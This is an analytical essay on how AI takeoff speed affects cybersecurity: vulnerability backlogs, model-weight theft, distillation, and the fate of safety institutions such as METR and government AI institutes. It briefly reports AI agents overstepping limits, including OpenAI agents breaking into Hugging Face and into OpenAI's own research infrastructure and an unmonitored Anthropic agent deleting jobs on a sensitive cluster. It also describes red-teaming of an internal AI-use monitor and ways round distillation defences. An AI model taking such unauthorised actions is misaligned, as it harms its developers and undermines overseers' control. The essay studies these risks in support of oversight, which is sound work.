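Each month, the backlog of open flaws grows by the number found minus the number fixed. Suppose AI steadily raises the number of flaws found in a group of programs from 100 to 1,000 a month, where it stays. Maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month at the start. As they train people and adopt better tools, they can fix 25 more each month than the month before, so they need 36 months to reach 1,000 a month.

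If AI takes *T* months to reach 1,000, the backlog after 36 months is 450 × (36 − *T*). The last column assumes that maintainers then continue at 1,000 a month and deal with flaws in the order they arrive.

| Time for AI to go from 100 to 1,000 flaws a month | Backlog after 36 months | Wait for a new flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0 | None |
| 18 months | 8,100 | 8 months |
| 6 months | 13,500 | 13.5 months |

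In this example, a faster takeoff leaves people exposed for longer even if attackers and defenders have the same AI, because only the defenders have to wait for a patch. The queue disappears if AI speeds up fixing as much as finding. It also matters much less if maintainers fix the dangerous flaws first. If only one flaw in ten is dangerous, there are never more than 100 dangerous ones a month, and maintainers could fix all of them promptly even in the bottom row.

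Fixing the most dangerous flaws first requires knowing which ones they are. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, describes an evaluation in which Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If nine in ten reports are marked urgent, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to fix first.

The real backlog has grown roughly as the example would suggest. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) showed that maintainers had fixed 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, leaving 1,499 open. By November, 4,458 were open, about three times as many. The share fixed had doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, and maintainers had not had long to deal with the newest reports. But they were fixing only about a hundred flaws a month, and at that rate clearing the backlog would take three to four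 years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

The security firm VulnCheck reports bleaker figures. In Anthropic's public ledger, which tracks individual findings, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed.

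The figure of 629 is probably the better guide to how many flaws remain open, because it includes every patch maintainers have released, whether or not the ledger marks the flaw as fixed. VulnCheck also takes the ledger's roughly 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Either way, most of the reported flaws are still open.

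The ledger covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Mythos on their own products and fix the flaws they find without listing them there, so the overall record may be better. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the browser maker Mozilla fixed hundreds in one release. A company with money and its own engineers can evidently fix flaws much faster when it has to, but its customers still have to install the updates.

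### What the steady exploited share shows

By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the CVE system, the international catalogue of known flaws. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI, according to VulnCheck in Loupia (2026), *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. APNIC attributes some of the growth to other causes, such as organisations recording a backlog of old flaws.

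Attackers are known to have used about 1.4 percent of the flaws, or 1,363 of them. VulnCheck says this share has stayed stable, so the surge in discoveries has not made the average flaw more likely to be exploited. But if the number of flaws doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, and that number matters more to defenders than the percentage.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit should have fallen by about half if AI were finding mostly harmless ones, or if attackers could handle only a fixed number. VulnCheck (2026) reported that in the first half of the year, attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3 percent, close to the overall rate. Flaws found with AI thus seem about as useful to attackers as others. The flaws Anthropic found are an exception so far, with only two of 442 exploited.

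Google's researchers use a different count but see a similar trend. They recorded an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025 (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Zero-days, which attackers use before a fix is available, rose less, from 8 to 11 a month. Exploitation is growing, but AI's new ability to find flaws has not led to anything like a collapse of computer security.

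The share also omits attacks that nobody noticed. Attackers have had little time to use a flaw published in October, so the figure for 2026 may still rise. The share counts a flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand.

It also gives no information about speed. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future, another security firm, told Carrier Management (2026) that attackers' average time had fallen from 72 hours to 24. The two firms measure very different things, so their figures do not belong in one series, but both figures fell. However, The Next Web reports that VulnCheck found about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. If those periods are comparable, attacks this quick have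 hardly become more common.

Defenders were already slower than attackers. According to the credit rating agency Moody's, as quoted in SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*, the first attack in 2025 came an average of 44 days after a flaw was published. The companies Moody's rates took a median of about 59 days to fix flaws that ransomware gangs were using. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Few organisations outside the government face such a deadline.

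### How defenders could come out ahead

A program contains a limited number of flaws. Suppose it has 1,000, its programmers add 10 a month, and defenders find and fix 60 a month. The total falls by 50 a month and reaches zero after 20 months. From then on, an attacker with the same AI has almost nothing to find. Better AI for both sides would help the attacker at first and the defender later.

Something like this may already be happening. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN.net, one commenter suspected that people now report flaws faster than programmers create them, and hoped that the surge in reports was clearing a long backlog. rgmoore (2026), in *Significant raise of reports*, replied that maintainers should use AI to examine new code just as closely before accepting it. In the example, this would mean fewer than 10 new flaws a month.

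Formal verification could go further. Testing shows that a program works on the inputs someone tried, whereas formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that the program has some property on every input the proof covers. It used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it found.

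Once software is proven to be free of a certain kind of flaw, no future AI can find a flaw of that kind in it. But these proofs cover narrow properties. One result shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for one type of chip cannot crash with a memory error, on any input up to a set size. Memory errors make up most of the flaws in Anthropic's published list, so ruling them out would be valuable. But a program with no memory errors can still let the wrong person log in. One of the two Anthropic-discovered flaws that attackers have used was in how the publishing software Ghost handled database queries, and a proof of memory safety would not have prevented it.

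Developers can also give defenders a head start by restricting who may use their best models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks of its restricted-access scheme. Anthropic admitted more organisations over the summer. In October it reorganised the scheme into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

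This deliberately uses what Toner calls the adaptation buffer. Chan and colleagues estimate that open models are about four months behind closed ones. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, a flaw that takes three months to patch everywhere is harmless as long as someone finds it in the first month. A flaw that takes nine months to patch leaves people exposed for at least five. Defenders also lose their head start early if someone steals the model.

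### The slowest systems

Fixing a flaw in some network equipment can take about nine months. The security company Qualys studied more than a billion records of organisations fixing flaws that attackers were known to use. According to a summary by the website Random Chaos, organisations took an average of 263 days to fix a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, which runs network equipment. They were dealing with 6.5 times as many flaws as in 2022, yet the share of critical ones still open after a week had risen from 56 to 63 percent. Qualys sells tools for managing such flaws, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the pattern is what one would expect if flaws arrive faster than staff can fix them.

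VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* adds that averages hide the worst cases, because systems that are hard to reach stay unpatched for far longer. Some old devices will never get a patch because their manufacturers have stopped supporting them, so their owners have to replace them, disconnect them or accept the risk. Better AI does little to speed up that choice, and a hospital cannot quickly replace every scanner. Removing the flaws from new software would not protect this equipment from attackers, who would have much better tools.

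Safety margins in cryptography can shrink quickly. RSA, a common encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that were multiplied to make it. Researchers track progress with a public set of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of a coding agent on 3 September 2026, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude 16 days later.

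The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines, without needing a new mathematical method. Part of the sudden jump may therefore reflect how little effort people had recently put into the record. Even so, anyone who relied on the slow pace of past records would have been just as wrong. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Longer keys remain much harder to factor, and switching to them is simple on a modern server, but a device that supports only short keys has to be replaced.

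In August 2026, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability in one of its models. Under the company's 2025 safety framework, "critical" roughly means a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker than demonstrating it, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had done so within hours, and Bloomberg reported that the same work would probably have taken a human weeks.

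If a model with that ability became widely available now, thousands of flaws that maintainers know about would still be unfixed, along with many more that nobody has checked. A five-year takeoff would give maintainers a reasonable chance to fix most of them first and give owners time to replace some of their oldest equipment. In a one-year takeoff, most of that work would be unfinished when attackers got their best tools, even if secure software eventually became the norm.

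## Whether AI companies can protect their models from theft

Restricting access to the best bug-finding models gives defenders a head start only as long as nobody steals the models. The leading AI companies can probably stop ordinary criminals from stealing their models' weights, but there is good reason to doubt they could stop a determined government. Rivals have also learned to copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. A fast takeoff makes each theft more damaging and leaves companies less time to improve their security.

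### What there is to steal

The weights are the most valuable single item. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect them, pointed out that they contain the results of everything a developer spends on chips, data and research. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only chips and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. Running GPT-4 cost an estimated half a cent or less for about 750 words. The developer could not see what the thief did with the model or switch it off.

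The best weights may belong to models the public has never used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes such a model, which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work but the company had no plans to release.

Training methods are easier to steal than model weights because they are much smaller. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about half an hour at a gigabyte per second but 23 days at a megabyte per second, so a company that limits how fast data can leave its systems has a good chance of noticing the theft. A ten-page description of a new training method can be copied in a fraction of a second even at the slower speed, or an engineer can memorize it. RAND makes the same point about a model's architecture, and adds that many more people need to know the architecture than need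 to read the weights.

Companies can guard their model weights well and still have their methods stolen. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reported that red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, had got into Anthropic's Slack, a workplace chat service, through flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI also relies on Slack. Securing the weights does not protect a new method if researchers discuss it there.

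Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but a thief with the training method and enough chips can train new models and improve on them. A model's outputs are less valuable than either, but any customer can collect them, and a rival can use them to train its own model, a process called distillation.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

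| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Measures that nearly every technology company already has |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets, but not insiders | Good practice throughout the company, with the weights on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
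| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except when customers are using the model; eight independent layers |

In 2024, RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet possible. Companies would need equipment that nobody had developed, such as tamper-resistant devices designed to run AI models, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Level 4 calls for confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. The technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024, although the experts expected it to be feasible soon.

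Level 4 may also require companies to change how they set up their data centres. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a report on espionage against data centres, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that companies could end up with dozens of sites that "can't be retrofitted" to the necessary standard. A company that discovers this at the start of a six-month takeoff will not have time to build replacements.

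The levels are only a rough guide. Some of the experts thought the measures in level 3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts said the weights could be secure only if the company limited access to a few dozen people at most, but others called such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

### The December 2026 reviews

About two and a half years after RAND's study, the two leading companies had apparently not gone beyond level 3. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security,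 told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Anthropic disputed the story's description of the assessments and said that RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) mentions RAND only as the author of the scale, so it is unclear who did the assessments. Reviewers without inside access could easily miss a safeguard, though they could also miss a weakness. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately replied to its questions.

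According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several newly discovered flaws, and it said that no leading AI developer could stop these attackers. RAND's level 3 requires protection against insiders, so Anthropic could well fall just short of it by excluding the most sophisticated ones.

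Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from new suppliers, some of which have weaker security. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. As companies close off other ways to copy a model, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been trying to improve their security. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones. OpenAI told the Financial Times in November that it treats protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance". Anthropic vets its staff and monitors them for signs of insider risk. It has told investors that people apply for jobs there under false identities, and that states or competitors might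 pressure employees after they join.

AI systems can be insiders too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. At Anthropic, an agent that nobody was monitoring deleted many jobs on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Staff learned about the agent only because of the damage, so an agent that copied files without causing damage might have gone unnoticed. RAND's advice to give fewer people access to the weights will be harder to follow if companies automate their research with thousands of agents that can access sensitive systems.

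Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow development. A company in a close race may not want to slow down alone. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says governments should require the companies to do more, and OpenAI has also asked governments to make developers secure the systems they control.

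A company that skips security to stay six months ahead gains little over a rival that can steal its latest model. Some people in the industry argue that slowing down for security would let China catch up, but Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that this is "an illusion".

### Copying a model through its answers

To distil a rival's model, a company first has to collect many of the model's answers. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning, because they show how it reached the result. It is normal for a developer to distil its own models, but American AI companies forbid competitors to distil theirs.

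In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies wanted to copy the models' abilities in reasoning, coding, mathematics and acting as an agent. Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

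The companies got around limits on Chinese customers by using resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They also spread their requests over many accounts and providers, which makes distillation hard to spot. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and produces a real improvement in a dangerous ability. Spread over 200 accounts, 10,000 transcripts is only 50 per account, which is not unusual for a legitimate customer.

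The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it made their development significantly faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from other models. But "significantly" faster could mean by a few weeks or by a year, and how long an American lead would last depends heavily on which it is.

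Some of the advisory's details are questionable. It says DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025 and was meant to train its R1 and V3 models. But it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used, and those came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The advisory may just have the dates wrong. Its list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which wasn't secret, since OpenAI lets anyone download its weights.

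The number of tokens indicates how hard the companies tried, but the bigger question is how much the copied data improved the Chinese models. Anthropic has some more direct evidence from training basic models on transcripts from its own products, with and without its defences against distillation. One defence replaces Claude's reasoning with a summary, and another has a smaller model shorten the text Claude writes between actions. With the defences on, the trained models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, though the results for biology were mixed. So the original transcripts do transfer some abilities. Anthropic says the defences are not yet highly robust against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

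In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that some American firms help supply the data. The committees drew on the September advisory, so their report does not independently confirm it.

The committees offer more useful evidence about the size of the lead. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume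 that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

This does not show that Zhipu copied Mythos Preview, which few people were allowed to use. Zhipu may have distilled weaker American models and done the rest through its own research. Restricting access can also fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key, and they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before an outsider tipped off Anthropic. They did not get the weights. Even if Anthropic had blocked all unauthorized access, the restriction would have delayed wide access to this ability by only about five months.

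### Why a faster takeoff raises the stakes

If AI progressed at four times its ordinary pace, a thief who closed a six-month gap would gain the equivalent of two years of progress at the ordinary pace. Security work would not speed up as much, because AI can help a company search its own code for flaws but does much less to speed up vetting employees or replacing a data centre. The table shows how far AI would advance during a security programme of 30 months, which is about the time since RAND's study.

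| Pace of AI progress | Progress contained in a six-month lead | Progress during a 30-month security programme |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 5 years |
| Four times as fast | 2 years | 10 years |

If AI progresses at four times the ordinary pace, a company that starts building defences suited to its current model will finish them after the equivalent of ten years of ordinary progress. States will want the company's newer model much more than the current one, and may have much better AI to help them steal it.

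But a long takeoff gives thieves more time to try. Suppose the chance of a successful theft is 0.5 percent a month, and the thief is always six months behind. The next table compares 18-month and 60-month takeoffs that cover the same total progress at a steady pace. The expected loss is the chance of theft multiplied by the share of the takeoff's progress that the thief gains.

| Takeoff | Chance of at least one theft | Share of takeoff in a six-month lead | Expected loss |
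|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 9% | One third | 2.9% of takeoff |
| 60 months, same security throughout | 26% | One tenth | 2.6% |
| 60 months, with the monthly chance cut to 0.1% after 30 months | 17% | One tenth | 1.7% |

In the first two rows, the longer takeoff makes theft about three times as likely, but each theft transfers about a third as much, so the effects nearly cancel out. A slower takeoff substantially reduces the damage from theft only in the last row, where the company uses the extra time to improve its security.

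Stolen weights go out of date, and do so faster in a fast takeoff, but the calculation treats every theft as equally useful to the thief. If AI progress runs at four times the ordinary pace, then six months after a theft the original developer is ahead by what would ordinarily be two years of progress. The thief then has to steal another model, unless the first one is good enough to do AI research.

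The theft of a training method may matter more than the theft of any one model. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, warns that someone would probably steal the method for training one. This is plausible, since a method is small and many employees may know parts of it. The thief would still need chips. With a tenth as many as the leader, it could run only about a tenth as many automated researchers, and it might remain behind. But those researchers would improve the thief's own AI, so it would no longer need further thefts to keep improving.

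### Security and outside scrutiny

AI companies could adopt very strict security before takeoff begins. The main argument against this is that it would also hide AI progress from the people who are supposed to oversee it. If only a few dozen employees know what the newest model can do, fewer people can object to how the company uses it. Governments and the public might not learn of an intelligence explosion until most of it had happened.

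Secrecy already limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic's August report lists ten measures that protect its weights, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. There is good reason to hide this from attackers, but readers then cannot judge how well the measures work. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment raise the same problem. A company could also cite security or competition to hide bad news, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing this from legitimate secrecy.

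The conflict between transparency and security is fairly mild for model weights. An auditor can question and test a model through a secure connection without being able to copy it, and a company can publish test results without making theft easier. The conflict is greater for methods, because an estimate of how much a company's algorithms have improved is useful for predicting takeoff, but the details behind the estimate are just what a rival would want.

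Letting a few vetted outside auditors see secret material is a reasonable compromise between secrecy and outside scrutiny. A METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system that monitors AI use inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. A foreign government could bribe or threaten an auditor, but a handful of auditors adds little to the risk from a company's own employees and agents. But vetting auditors and agreeing on what they may publish can take months. If companies tighten security first and arrange access for auditors later, a short takeoff could be over before the auditors get in.

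## Whether safety institutions strengthen or weaken as AI speeds up

Outside auditors, company safety teams and government institutes all need money, access to AI companies' work, and enough authority that people act on their findings. One prediction is that they will gain all three as AI speeds up, because visible danger will alarm people. Another is that competition, secrecy and political attacks will weaken them.

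The hopeful prediction is that frightening incidents will strengthen safety institutions. After an AI system does something frightening, politicians find it easier to pass a budget or a law, companies worry about lawsuits, and more researchers want to work on the problem. In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects long lulls broken by short bursts of legislation after "some scary thing happens". A faster takeoff would produce more scares per year, but each might come before governments have dealt with the one before.

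The prediction that safety institutions will weaken relies on pressures that grow as AI speeds up. If AI progresses at four times the ordinary pace, a company that holds back a model for a two-week safety review gives up eight weeks of ordinary progress. The details of its research also become more valuable to rivals, so it publishes less. And as more profit and military power depend on AI, more people have a reason to fight anyone who might slow it down.

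Safety institutions can become stronger in absolute terms and weaker relative to AI, because they can grow more slowly than their workload. If an institute increases its staff by 50% while the amount of AI work it has to check doubles, the share it can check falls to three quarters of what it was.

### Company safety teams

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

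Both accounts describe senior staff handling different risks separately, and they differ mostly on whether that still counts as a team. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web makes a fair case for each arrangement. A central team's warnings can become easy to ignore, whereas specialists who work alongside the engineers know the models better. But those specialists may find it harder to stop a product that their own colleagues are about to ship, and outsiders have no obvious team to hold responsible.

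In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left the company (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It had already dissolved two safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Its head of ethics left after less than a year (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*). Dylan Scandinaro ran Preparedness for only about five months before moving to study AI that improves itself.

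The company's formal rules have become stricter, however. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough. The company also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. Written rules can stay in place after the people who wrote them leave, but someone still has to be willing to reject a weak safety case. The people who can reject one work for the company that wants to release the model.

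Faster AI progress probably did not cause the reorganisation. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, described it as streamlining. Chief executive Sam Altman had told staff to spend less time on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Leaders were also leaving other departments, and Business Insider counted twelve executive departures in 2026. These are ordinary commercial reasons, although OpenAI would be under less commercial pressure if AI were improving slowly and earning little.

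Anthropic's disclosures are evidence for the hopeful prediction. Its August risk report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, as The Next Web reported. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) he credits the company with revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet, assuming it did not leave out the worst. Still, the report shows that a safeguard can be missing for most of a year at a company that takes safety seriously.

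Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress had a similarly mixed result. In a November securities filing, where false statements can bring legal penalties, the company announced that it had met the threshold. But Anthropic decides for itself when it has met the threshold, and its announcement came about four months after the models appeared that METR thought might already have crossed it.

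### Outside evaluators

Companies have let METR see more of their work, but have recently let it publish less of what it found. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* omitted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. For its autumn assessment, METR saw Anthropic's internal records, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from what METR published.

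This is roughly what we would expect if companies become more secretive as their research speeds up, since details of how they are accelerating it are most useful to rivals at that point. But the comparison is weak evidence of a trend because the two studies had different subjects. Training methods are much easier to leave out of a study of misbehaving agents than out of a study of research speed.

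METR has been willing to contradict the companies that give it access. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it, and relied partly on its own later tests of the model. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

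Anthropic cooperated with this criticism by giving METR a draft of its internal review and answering more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*. METR expected the company to revise the public report. By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI wrote a "large majority" of the code it added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the August report too and concluded in November that it understated the acceleration of Anthropic's research, so the outside evaluator had identified the right problem months before measuring it.

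Such reviews are slow compared with a fast takeoff. Anthropic published its August report six months after the previous one, and METR's criticism appeared nearly three months later. If a six-month takeoff began just after one of these reports, it would be over by the time Anthropic published the next, and METR's review would come about three months after that. METR also has no legal power to demand access, so a company that disliked its conclusions could decline the next review.

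### The American and British AI institutes

The two governments that did most to set up AI testing have since moved in opposite directions. The American AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, began in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Announcing the change, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

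In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

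The centre now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics worry that political appointees will change or suppress its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

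The centre had little influence in the past. It had apparently tested a model a few days before the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, but its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes that decision as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, several business leaders and cabinet members.

The table compares the centre with Britain's AI Security Institute.

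| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding before the latest increases | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, or $15 million including a temporary loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as the American centre | Small, but with strong technical expertise |
| Funding changes announced or proposed in 2026 | An extra £120 million | A bill that would allow up to $20 million a year |
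| Power to make companies follow its advice | None | None |

The British funding figure is an estimate from two American comparisons. ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times the centre's $10 million, while Transformer puts it at almost six times the centre's $15 million. The ratios differ mostly because of the loan.

The extra money seems to make a practical difference. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found, though some American findings may be secret. The British institute also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

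### Less public testing in the United States

In June 2026, the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. The ban does not seem to have been total, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In October, Scale AI published a test of how well models handle dangerous chemistry, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

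The government still planned to test models. On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber-defence agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. In a letter later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing, noting that the centre's public tests of DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

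American officials may therefore know more about dangerous AI than they did a year ago, while everyone else knows less. That trade-off could be reasonable for protecting military systems, since the NSA has far more money and expertise than the centre. It is worse for a hospital choosing a model or a researcher checking a company's safety claims, and it makes the quality of the government's own testing harder to judge.

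### Support without much money

The American centre has supporters in government, think tanks and industry. In January 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In March, the conservative America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) called for more funding for the centre and protection from political turnover. The think tank IFP argues that $15 million is too little for the tasks the administration has given the centre, and OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding. Republican representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

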